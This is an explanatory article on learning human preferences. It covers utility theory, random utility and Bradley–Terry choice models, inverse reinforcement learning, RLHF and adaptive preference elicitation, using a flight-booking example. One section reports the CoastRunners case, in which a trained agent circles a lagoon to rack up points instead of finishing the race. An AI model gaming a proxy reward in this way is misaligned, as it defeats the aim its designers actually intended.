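# Learning What People Want: Preference Elicitation, Models of Human Choice, and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

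## What is a preference model, and why would an AI system need one?

A preference model is a formal description of what a person wants, usually a function that gives higher numbers to options the person likes better. Economists fit such models to predict what shoppers or commuters will choose. An AI system that acts on somebody's behalf needs one as a standard for choosing between courses of action. A programmer can write that standard by hand, or the system can learn it from the person's answers to questions, past behaviour, or judgements about which of two results is better. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025), a Stanford textbook, treats learning from preferences as a field of its own, with roots in economics, psychology and the study of how people use computers.

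A small example holds most of the ideas. An assistant books flights for a traveller, and there are two on offer. Flight A costs $300 and takes 9 hours. Flight B costs $480 and takes 5 hours. The traveller cares about money and time, and an hour of travel is as bad for them as paying v dollars:

utility = −price − v × hours

Flight A therefore scores −300 − 9v and flight B scores −480 − 5v. B costs $180 more and saves four hours, so B is better exactly when v exceeds 45. Someone who would pay $60 to avoid an hour in transit should fly B, and someone who would pay only $20 should fly A. The assistant has the prices, the durations and the formula, but not the value of v.

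### Preferences and utility functions

An outcome is a way things may turn out, in this case having made the trip on a certain flight at a certain price. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that many economists treat preferences as only dispositions to choose, while most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference matters when a machine infers preferences from choices. If a traveller clicks on A, she prefers A on the economists' view, but on the philosophers' view the click is only evidence that she does, since she may have misread the arrival time. A person may also have no ranking until somebody asks, because few people have a settled v.

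A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do. Choices that involve chance require more, as an example from the encyclopedia shows. One gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Renumbering the top outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better. An assistant that has to weigh a cheap connection against a one-in-ten risk of missing it therefore needs numbers whose differences are meaningful, not only their order.

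In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested using gambles to measure the distances. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok gets a value of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

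### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Ramsey's measurement assumes that people value a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences must meet for this to hold. The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities.

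Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, ranking one higher or holding them equal. "No idea" is not a permitted answer.

Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A, which rules out circular preferences. The usual argument for it is that someone with such preferences would swap A for B, then B for C, and then pay to swap C for A, ending up with A again but less money.

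Continuity requires that for any good, middling and bad outcome, some gamble between the good and the bad is as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. It therefore implies that no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it is unacceptable. Many people object that they would not risk their lives for $10. One reply, given in the encyclopedia, is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

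Independence requires that a choice between two lotteries not depend on what they have in common. Suppose a traveller prefers B to A, then learns that a strike may cancel the trip. If cancellation is equally likely for both tickets and both would be fully refunded, the traveller should still prefer the ticket for B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u exists such that the person always ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum over outcomes of probability times utility:

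EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

The preferences determine u up to a choice of scale and zero point. Any other function that represents them has the form a·u + b, with a positive, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is set to 1 and Cardiff to 5, Bangkok becomes 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Working in cents or adding 1,000 to every flight's score would not change the assistant's choice. Because the scale and zero point are arbitrary, one person's numbers can't be compared with another's. Two travellers could agree on every lottery even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

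The theorem describes someone who chooses consistently. It does not establish that people are consistent, that they want what is good for them, or that anyone calculates utilities in their head. Real people break the axioms. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert argues that essentially none of the four hold for the people whose judgements are used to train AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One can still fit a utility function to inconsistent people, but it is then an approximation, and the theorem does not establish how good it is.

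### Rewards, policies and trajectories

Choosing between two flights is a single decision. Many systems make long runs of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next, and here the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard framework, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that determines how much later rewards count. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

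V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

For the booking assistant, a state would include the flights found so far and what the traveller has told it. The actions would include searching, asking a question and buying a ticket. One session, from request to ticket, is a trajectory. Its total reward might be the utility of the flight bought, minus a penalty for the nuisance of each question. For a language model, the trajectory is a prompt and its answer, and the policy is the network that produces the answer.

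So total reward plays much the same role as utility, and writers often use the two words interchangeably. Lambert objects to this in *The Nature of Preferences*. "Reward" came into computing from the psychology of animal conditioning, and the methods built around it assume a fixed signal with a clear goal, whereas human preferences change over time. The distinction also matters in practice, because a utility function is a claim about a person and can be false, while a reward function is whatever quantity training increases and can be wrong only relative to someone's purpose.

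### Why not write the objective down?

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a reward function failing its purpose. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would track the race well enough. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and drove in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored about 20 percent more, on average, than human players.

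The agent did what it was trained to do and found a policy that scored higher than finishing the course could. The fault lay entirely in the reward used as a stand-in for the real aim. DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate how rewards meant to help a learner along the way can change which policy is best. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the underlying worry in 1960, in a passage that *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes at the start. He wrote that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should check that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire."

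Hand-written objectives can work, despite the failure in the 2016 game. OpenAI acknowledges in its own account that imperfect measures often work well, and Arora and Doshi add that a rough reward is enough in many domains. Objectives are harder to write when several things matter at once and somebody has to state how much of one is worth giving up for another. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, since few drivers could write down exactly how they trade one consideration against another. The flight assistant has the same problem. A programmer who tells it to find the cheapest flight sets v to zero, so it would choose a forty-hour itinerary to save a dollar, while telling it to find the fastest flight makes v infinite. Any rule in between requires the programmer to guess v, when it is the traveller who has the information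 needed to set it.

### Predicting people and inferring what they want

Data about people can be used in two different ways. One is to copy or predict what they do. Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, and its simplest form, behavioural cloning, predicts the demonstrator's next action. OpenAI suggested this as one remedy for the boat's behaviour, because nearly all human players try to finish the course and an agent that copied them would too. But such an agent would also copy their mistakes, and it would have little to guide it in situations they never faced.

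The other purpose is to infer what people want, so that a system can pursue it by means they did not use or in situations they have not faced. Suppose the traveller once chose B over A, and chose with care. Then v is above 45. Now suppose a new flight, C, costs $390 and takes 6 hours. It costs $90 more than A and saves three hours, which is worth it for anyone whose v exceeds 30, so this traveller must prefer C to A despite never having seen C. The earlier choice does not settle whether the traveller prefers C to B, because that is true only if v is below 90. A system can use the record of that choice to draw conclusions about C only if it first converts the record into a statement about v.

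The main argument for learning rewards rather than policies is that rewards transfer better to new environments. Arora and Doshi explain that a small change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task."

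An inferred reward transfers better than a copied policy if the data are rich enough to identify the reward. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The choice of B over A is compatible with a v of 46 or 400, but travellers with those two values would choose differently once C was available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that, for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour arises from reward, a reward learned in one environment need not lead to the best policy in another, even when the two environments differ only slightly. More varied evidence helps. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that transfer is possible when experts demonstrate a task under sufficiently different conditions, and presents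 a method for selecting the conditions that will reduce uncertainty about the reward.

An inferred reward can be used to predict behaviour or to train a machine to perform a task well. Arora and Doshi describe researchers who inferred the preferences behind taxi drivers' routes only to predict the routes. For that purpose, the model should capture a driver's bad habits too. They also describe researchers who inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and then trained a real remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres. The pilot's mistakes were noise in that case, because the aim was to fly well.

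A system that infers what a person wants should help them get it, rather than adopt the want as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and correctly infers that they want coffee. The robot should not start wanting coffee itself. Its objective should be to satisfy the person's reward function, which it doesn't know and has to learn about.

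### Asking, watching and comparing

Researchers have tried to learn that unknown in three main ways. Decision analysts ask a client selected questions, such as one about the lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and build a utility function from the answers. The flight assistant could do the same by asking whether the traveller would pay $180 to arrive four hours sooner.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They already identified a key difficulty, which is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. An assistant built on IRL would try to infer the traveller's preferences from past bookings.

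Comparisons are useful when people can recognise a good result but can't produce one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability of each choice based on the difference in scores, and then trained a policy on that reward function. The researchers saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip by hand, but about an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do one.

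That work led to the form of RLHF that developers now apply to language models, in which they train the model using a reward fitted to human judgements of its answers. Fitting such a reward is closely related to the IRL problem, yet Lambert finds little mention of IRL in the RLHF literature. He attributes this mainly to the engineering path developers took to reach a stable method.

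## How do inconsistent choices become a utility function?

Suppose the flight assistant offers its traveller flights A and B on a hundred occasions, and she takes B 77 times and A 23 times. A utility function alone can't account for this, because if B had the higher utility, she would take it every time. The usual remedy is what economists call a random utility model. Each option has a fixed utility, a random amount shifts it up or down at the moment of choice, and the person takes whichever option comes out higher.

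The inconsistency is useful. If she chose B every time, the assistant would learn only that she prefers B. A split of 77 to 23 is also evidence of how much she prefers it, because people rarely choose an option they value much less.

### Where the choice models came from

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting. He noted that one person gives different answers about the same two samples on different occasions, and concluded that the impression a sample makes fluctuates around a typical value. He defined his scale so that these fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In his simplest version, all samples fluctuate equally widely and independently of each other, and the distance between two of them is

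S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 × x

where x is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of choices below it. For a share of 77 percent, x is about 0.74, so B sits 1.04 units above A. One unit is the standard deviation of a single impression.

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a simpler formula, in which each option has a positive "worth" π:

P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

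An option with three times its rival's worth wins three times out of four. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his interest came from taste tests, where judges tire if they have to assess many samples at once. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used the same formula for chess players in the 1920s. Writing each worth as exp(βu), where u is the option's utility, gives the form that machine learning uses:

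P(i over j) = σ(β(uᵢ − uⱼ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here σ is the logistic function and β is the rationality coefficient. If β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As β grows, they pick the better option more reliably. For a traveller who values an hour at v = $60, flight A has a utility of −840 and flight B has −780, a difference of $60. With β at 0.02 per dollar, she chooses B with probability σ(1.2), or about 0.77.

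In practice the normal and logistic versions give very similar results, and Bradley prefers the logistic one mainly because it is easier to extend. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a psychological account that distinguishes them. If an impression is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution approaches a normal one, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the largest of those stimuli, its distribution typically approaches the skewed Gumbel distribution, and independent Gumbel noise gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

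The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the formula in 1959 to menus of any length. He derived it from a single axiom, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer:

P(i from menu S) = πᵢ / (sum of π over everything in S)

If flight C ($390, 6 hours) is added to the menu, the same traveller picks A, B and C with probabilities of 9.6, 32.0 and 58.3 percent. If C then sells out, under Luce's axiom she divides its share between A and B in proportion to their current probabilities, so B's share becomes 32.0 / 41.6, which is 77 percent again.

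The economist Daniel McFadden connected these formulas to measurable attributes such as price and travel time. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), a working paper published in 1974, first set out the method. Because utility depended on attributes, the model could forecast demand for an option that nobody had tried. McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he looked for an "acid test" of this ability and found it in BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco. Econlib reports that the official forecast was for 15 percent of travellers to use BART, while McFadden predicted 6.3 percent. The actual share was close to his figure.

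McFadden also interpreted the noise differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that the psychologists saw individual choice as inherently random, whereas McFadden saw it as deterministic and attributed the noise to what the analyst doesn't know. The formula is the same, but the meaning of β changes. To the psychologists, a low β means that the traveller is erratic, while to McFadden it may only mean that the assistant's formula leaves out legroom. Adding legroom would then raise β without any change in the traveller.

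### Fitting the model to choices

To fit a Bradley–Terry model, one looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If a person chose i over j on aᵢⱼ occasions, and the answers are independent of each other, the log-likelihood of the whole record is

log L = sum over all ordered pairs of aᵢⱼ × log P(i over j)

Bradley works through the calculation for a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. Version 2 won 205 of its 261 comparisons. The procedure runs as follows:

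1. Give every version the same worth, 0.25.
2. For each version, take every rival in turn and divide the number of comparisons between the two by the sum of their current worths. Add up the results.
3. Divide the version's wins by that total to get its new worth. For version 2 this is 205 / (261 / 0.5), or 0.39.
4. Rescale the four worths so that they sum to one, which puts version 2 at 0.41, and return to step 2.

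About ten rounds are usually enough for four-decimal accuracy. The final worths are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody had compared versions 3 and 4, but the fitted worths imply that version 3 would win 62 percent of the time. Bradley then tested the model against one that gives every pair its own probability, and found no reason to doubt the simpler model. *Efficient Computation of Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (Newman, 2023) gives a different iteration that reaches the same answers, sometimes over a hundred times faster.

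Large models need another way to find the same maximum. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describes gradient ascent, which takes the outcome of each comparison (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), subtracts the predicted probability, and moves the two utilities apart or together in proportion to the remainder. If the traveller takes B, as expected, the remainder is 0.23 and B's utility rises slightly, but if she takes A, the remainder is −0.77 and B's utility drops by more. Chess's Elo system applies this update after every game. Gradient ascent also works when a neural network computes the utilities, as in RLHF reward models.

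Maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate if the record is too one-sided. If the traveller never picks A, for example, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between A and B grows. The general condition for a finite estimate, which Hamilton and colleagues take from earlier work, is that however one divides the options into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other.

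Bayesian fitting avoids this problem by starting from a prior, which gives each possible utility function a probability before the assistant sees any choices. Suppose the assistant knows that β is 0.02 and thinks v is either 20 or 60, with equal probability. A traveller picks B over A with probability 0.77 if v = 60 and 0.12 if v = 20. After seeing one choice of B, the assistant multiplies the prior probability of each v by the probability of choosing B given that v, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This puts the probability of v = 60 at 87 percent. If the traveller then chooses A, it falls to 63 percent. A single choice of B would prove that v exceeds 45 only if the traveller never slipped.

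With many options, there are too many combinations of utilities to list. The Stanford course gives each utility a normal prior and then samples. A computer proposes a small random change to one utility and calculates prior times likelihood before and after. It accepts the change if the product rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. After many thousands of steps, the values visited show which utilities are plausible and how uncertain each one is. This is slow for large data sets, but an assistant with only a few answers needs these estimates of uncertainty, particularly to decide what to ask next.

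### What the choices determine

Because the formula contains only differences, adding 1,000 to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every utility and halving β also changes nothing. The choices therefore can't reveal the zero point or separate the scale of utility from β. They can still reveal v, as two pairs of flights show. Let w_h be the effect of one hour saved on the log-odds of a choice, and w_p the effect of one extra dollar. The traveller picks B over A 77 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.2, and C over A 86 percent of the time, which is 1.8:

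4w_h − 180w_p = 1.2

3w_h − 90w_p = 1.8

The solution is w_h = 1.2 and w_p = 0.02, and their ratio is $60 an hour. Each weight is β multiplied by a utility weight. If the analyst measures utility in dollars, β is 0.02 per dollar and v is 60. The first pair alone would not have determined β and v, since many combinations of them produce 77 percent.

A second traveller might have weights of 6 and 0.1. Her v is also 60, but she picks B over A more than 99 times in 100. She may be more careful, or money and time may both matter more to her, and her choices fit either explanation. Ramsey's scale is based on gambles, whereas a choice model measures the distance between options by how consistently people choose between them. The formula doesn't ensure that the two measurements agree.

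### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom is now known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A standard counterexample, which Rodríguez includes in his notes on logit models, starts with commuters who are split evenly between a train and a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its paint. One would expect the bus riders to split, leaving the train with half the commuters and each bus with a quarter. But IIA requires the odds of train against red bus to stay at one to one, and the two buses are equally attractive, so the model assigns a third of the commuters to each of the three options, reducing the train's share from a half to a third.

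The problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent for each option. Whatever makes somebody dislike the red bus on a given morning makes them dislike the blue one too. Thurstone's full equation has a term for this correlation, but he set it to zero in his simpler versions to make the arithmetic manageable.

IIA can also fail for a group when it holds for every member. Suppose half the commuters always take the train and the other half always take a bus, choosing its colour at random. Adding a blue bus doesn't change any individual's odds of choosing the train over the red bus, but it changes the pooled odds from 1:1 to 2:1. Pooling can also hide preferences. Bradley describes two judges who compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. The first judge put the first diet far behind the others, and the second liked it best. In the combined data, the three diets do not differ significantly.

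Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that RLHF algorithms can reward responses that conflict with people's preferences because the underlying models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

Some violations are harder to repair. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues describe a choice between two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70 percent of people choose Paris and 30 percent choose London. The organiser then adds a third option, London without the coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 percent. Psychologists have observed such context effects in many kinds of choice, and in jays and honeybees. Correlated noise can't explain the rise, because in any random utility model where the existing options keep their utilities,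 adding a new option can't increase an existing option's share.

### A choice model with context effects

In work presented at NeurIPS 2024, De Peuter and colleagues keep a stable utility function and change the account of how people choose, rather than concluding that people have no stable preferences. They build on a cognitive model in which a person has only a noisy sense of how good each option is, but can also compare options attribute by attribute, with occasional errors. The person combines both sources of evidence and picks the option with the highest expected utility. For example, London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which gives someone unsure of their own valuations a reason to rate London with coffee more highly.

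Calculating exact choice probabilities in this model is intractable, because an observer would have to average over every impression the person might have had. The researchers therefore trained two neural networks on simulated choices. One estimates the expected utilities a person would arrive at from given impressions, and the other, the Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate (CRCS), predicts the resulting choices. A variant, LC-CRCS, also lets the weight on each attribute shift with the average attributes of the menu, an idea from an earlier model, the linear context logit (LCL).

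They tested the models on four sets of human choices. Participants chose among three hotels, judged which of two voting districts was more compact, chose among six hypothetical alternative-fuel cars, and ranked three rental properties by value. The table gives each model's error (negative log-likelihood, so lower is better) on choices held back from fitting.

| Data set | Bradley–Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
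|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

CRCS beats Bradley–Terry on all four, but only by 1 to 6 percent. LCL does best on the cars, and the researchers attribute this to having too few different menus to train their network on.

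The models differ much more in the utilities they infer. In the voting-district study, small groups had separately ranked six larger sets of districts, so the researchers could check whether utilities inferred from the pairwise choices reproduced those rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, Bradley–Terry scored 0.16 and CRCS scored 0.62. Two models can therefore predict choices almost equally well but infer different utilities. However, six sets of rankings are limited evidence, and the CRCS result depended on the researchers' prior assumptions about the model's parameters. CRCS also works only for menus of a fixed size, and if applied to language models, it would not account for the effort of reading and interpreting the answers.

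### When the link is wrong or unknown

The link function turns a utility difference into a choice probability. Bradley–Terry assumes this function is logistic. If the true link is different but people still choose the better option more than half the time, repeated comparisons of two options will still show which is better. However, the estimated utility differences may be wrong, and trade-offs such as v depend on them.

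Suppose our traveller has v = 60 and β = 0.02 as before, but one time in ten she clicks at random. She takes B over A 74 percent of the time. On a longer route, where she can save nine hours for $240 more, she takes the faster flight 95 percent of the time. Without the random clicks, the logistic formula would give 99.8 percent. An analyst who doesn't know about the random clicks fits the Bradley–Terry model to the 74 and 95 percent figures and gets a v of about $128. The assistant then books B over C, although she prefers C. More data on the same two pairs would not help, because the fitted model reproduces both percentages exactly. Data on a third pair would reveal the error, because the fitted model predicts that she takes C over A 72 percent of the time, and she actually does so 82 percent.

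Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid the problem by not estimating distances at all. They assume that the link is smooth, that a larger advantage always means a higher probability of winning, and that the link treats the two options symmetrically. The random clicker meets all of these conditions. Their algorithm trains a policy directly:

1. Make a small random change to the policy's parameters.
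2. Generate several batches of trajectories with the old policy and several with the changed one.
3. Ask a judge, for each pair of batches, which is better.
4. If the changed policy wins the majority, move the parameters in the direction of the change. If it loses, move them the opposite way. Then repeat.

Zhang and Ying prove that, under further smoothness conditions, this process approaches a policy that no small adjustment would noticeably improve, though it need not be the best policy. The judge compares batches of trajectories because, with single trajectories, a policy that is slightly better on most runs but disastrous on a few could win the majority vote despite being worse on average. Larger batches reduce that risk, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge a large batch accurately.

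The method also produces no utility function. An assistant trained this way might learn to book good flights for this traveller without estimating v, so it could not use v to predict other choices, such as whether she would pay $50 for a taxi that saves her an hour.

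## Which questions should a system ask a person?

The flight assistant could wait for its traveller to make more choices, or it could ask her questions. Asking is quicker because the assistant picks the question, but it uses up her patience. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) notes that few people would use a decision tool that needed an interview of several hours. But the assistant only has to learn enough about her to make the decision. To choose between flights A and B, it only needs to know whether v, the value she puts on an hour, is above or below $45.

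### Gambles, trade-offs, ratings and comparisons

The classic question in decision analysis is the standard gamble, such as Ramsey's choice between Bangkok and a lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam. In medicine, the interviewer asks a patient to imagine living with some condition, then asks whether they would take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. As with Bangkok, the value of p at which the answer changes is the utility of living with the condition. But Chajewska and colleagues report that this value depends on how the interviewer varies p. Lowering p in small steps can give a different result from alternating between high and low values.

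A trade-off question asks how much of one thing the person would give up for another. "What is an hour worth to you?" would determine v directly if travellers knew the answer. "Would you pay $50 to save an hour?" is easier to answer because it needs only a yes or a no.

A system can ask a person to rate one option at a time or to make a pairwise comparison, saying which of two options is better. In the robotics lecture *Learning from Human Feedback*, Bıyık illustrates the difference by showing a shade of blue and asking how dark it is, then showing two shades and asking which is darker. He concludes that people's ratings are often unreliable and prefers comparisons for teaching robots. But a comparison carries little information. A two-way answer can at best halve the possibilities, so the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

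### Why additive utilities need fewer questions

Suppose flights differ in price, duration, departure time and seat type, with five levels of each. That makes 625 possible flights, and a utility function with no structure needs 623 numbers once the scale and zero point are fixed. An additive utility gives each attribute its own term:

u(flight) = f₁(price) + f₂(duration) + f₃(departure) + f₄(seat)

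This needs only 15 numbers. The formula for v is simpler still, because both of its terms are straight lines.

An additive utility needs fewer numbers because it assumes that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others. Consider two gambles. The first gives even chances of a night flight with a bed and a day flight with an ordinary seat. The second gives even chances of a night flight with an ordinary seat and a day flight with a bed. Under an additive utility, the two have equal value, because each level of each attribute has the same probability in both. But most travellers would prefer the first, because they would want the bed at night. A generalised additive utility can represent this preference with a joint term for departure and seat, f₃(departure, seat), and separate terms for price and duration. It needs 31 numbers, still a small fraction of 623.

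Chajewska and colleagues used this kind of structure in a model of prenatal testing. Each outcome combined the test used, the condition of the fetus, whether the pregnancy was lost, what the parents knew and whether a later pregnancy succeeded. More than 70 combinations were realistic, but splitting the utility into smaller terms cut the number of unknowns to 27.

Some structure of this sort is unavoidable. Suppose we know only that people never object to having more of a good thing. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the option with the highest total utility for just two such people can take a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. For linear utilities, the best methods need a number of comparisons that grows only slightly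 faster than the number of attributes.

### Asking when the answer could change the decision

Suppose the assistant has no record of past choices and treats every v from $20 to $100 as equally likely. Flight B is better than A by 4v − 180 dollars. At the average v of $60, B is better by $60, so the assistant books B if it asks nothing.

The assistant could first ask, "Would you pay $50 to save an hour?" She says yes with probability 62.5 percent, and the assistant books B, as it would have done without asking. If she says no, which has probability 37.5 percent, her v lies between 20 and 50, with an average of 35. A is then better by $40 on average, so the assistant switches to A. The question is therefore worth 0.375 × $40, or $15.

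If the assistant asks about $80 instead, a yes again leads to B. A no leaves v between 20 and 80, with an average of 50, and B is still better by $20. The assistant books B either way, so the question has no value for this decision, even though the assistant would learn something about the traveller.

This quantity is the expected value of information. For a question q with possible answers r, it is

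EVOI(q) = sum over r of P(r) × (best expected utility after r) − (best expected utility now)

Chajewska and colleagues built an elicitation procedure on it. Their system starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can estimate from the recorded utilities of earlier patients. It then repeats four steps:

1. Find the strategy with the highest expected utility under the current distribution.
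2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now, by drawing utility functions at random and checking how much better each imagined patient would do with a strategy of her own. If the loss is below a set threshold, recommend the strategy and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the standard gamble question with the highest value of information.
4. Update the distribution in light of the answer.

A conventional interview asks about one outcome until it finds the point of indifference. This system can switch outcomes after every answer and never has to find an exact utility. A gamble could use any of infinitely many probabilities, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that, when the utilities of different outcomes are independent in the prior, the most valuable question is always at a point where two strategies tie. In the flight example, the tie is at $45. A question there is worth $15.63, exactly as much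 as learning v itself.

Prenatal testing shows why an individual's answers matter. The two available tests could detect a chromosomal abnormality, but both raised the risk of miscarriage. Clinicians had often applied one "universal" utility function and recommended testing to all women over 35. In the model, the best choice depended heavily on how the patient felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

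The procedure depends on a good prior. If the assistant had learned from business travellers that v lies between 60 and 100, it would assign no value to any question, since B is better for everyone in that range. A student with a v of 25 would then get flight B without a chance to object.

### Planning several questions ahead

Judging questions one at a time can undervalue questions that are useful only together. Suppose the traveller is about to take B when the assistant finds a similar flight that costs $40 less but leaves at 5 a.m. and involves a change of planes. Each inconvenience independently has an equal chance of not bothering her at all or bothering her as much as losing $100. On average, the two together are as bad as losing $100, so the assistant stays with B. Learning that she doesn't mind one of them would reduce that figure to $50, which is still more than the $40 saving. Neither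 question can change the booking on its own, so each has an EVOI of zero. But there is a one in four chance that she minds neither inconvenience and would save $40 by switching, so asking both questions is worth $10.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treats the whole conversation as a single decision problem to avoid this. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a Markov decision process in which the system can't see the state and has to infer it. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function, which stays fixed throughout. Asking a question costs something and produces an answer, which may be wrong. Making the final decision ends the process. If P is the system's current distribution over utility functions, the value of being in that position is the larger of two numbers:

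- the expected utility of the best decision now
- the best value, over all questions q, of −cost(q) + γ × (expected value of P after the answer to q)

The value of P appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a question includes the value of the later questions it makes worthwhile. If each question annoys the traveller as much as losing $2, the assistant should first ask about early mornings, then ask about the change of planes only if she doesn't mind early mornings. This costs $3 on average and gains $10.

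Exact solutions can't be computed because the possible utility functions and gambles each form a continuum. Boutilier approximates the value of each type of question ahead of time so that the system can respond quickly during the conversation. Keeping track of P is also difficult. In one of his representations, the number of pieces in P doubles with every answer, so the system eventually has to replace P with a simpler distribution.

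### Limiting the worst case

An assistant with no trustworthy prior can aim to avoid large mistakes. The regret of an option is how much worse it is for this person than the best option. An option's maximum regret is the largest regret consistent with everything the person has said so far, and the minimax regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Before the assistant asks anything, booking B could cost the traveller up to $100, if her v is 20, and booking A could cost her up to $220, if her v is 100. The rule therefore selects B, with a worst-case regret of $100. If she answers yes to the $50 question, B is certain to be right. If she answers no, the assistant books A, and she loses at most $20, when v is close to 50. The question cuts the worst-case regret from $100 to $20, and the calculation uses no probabilities.

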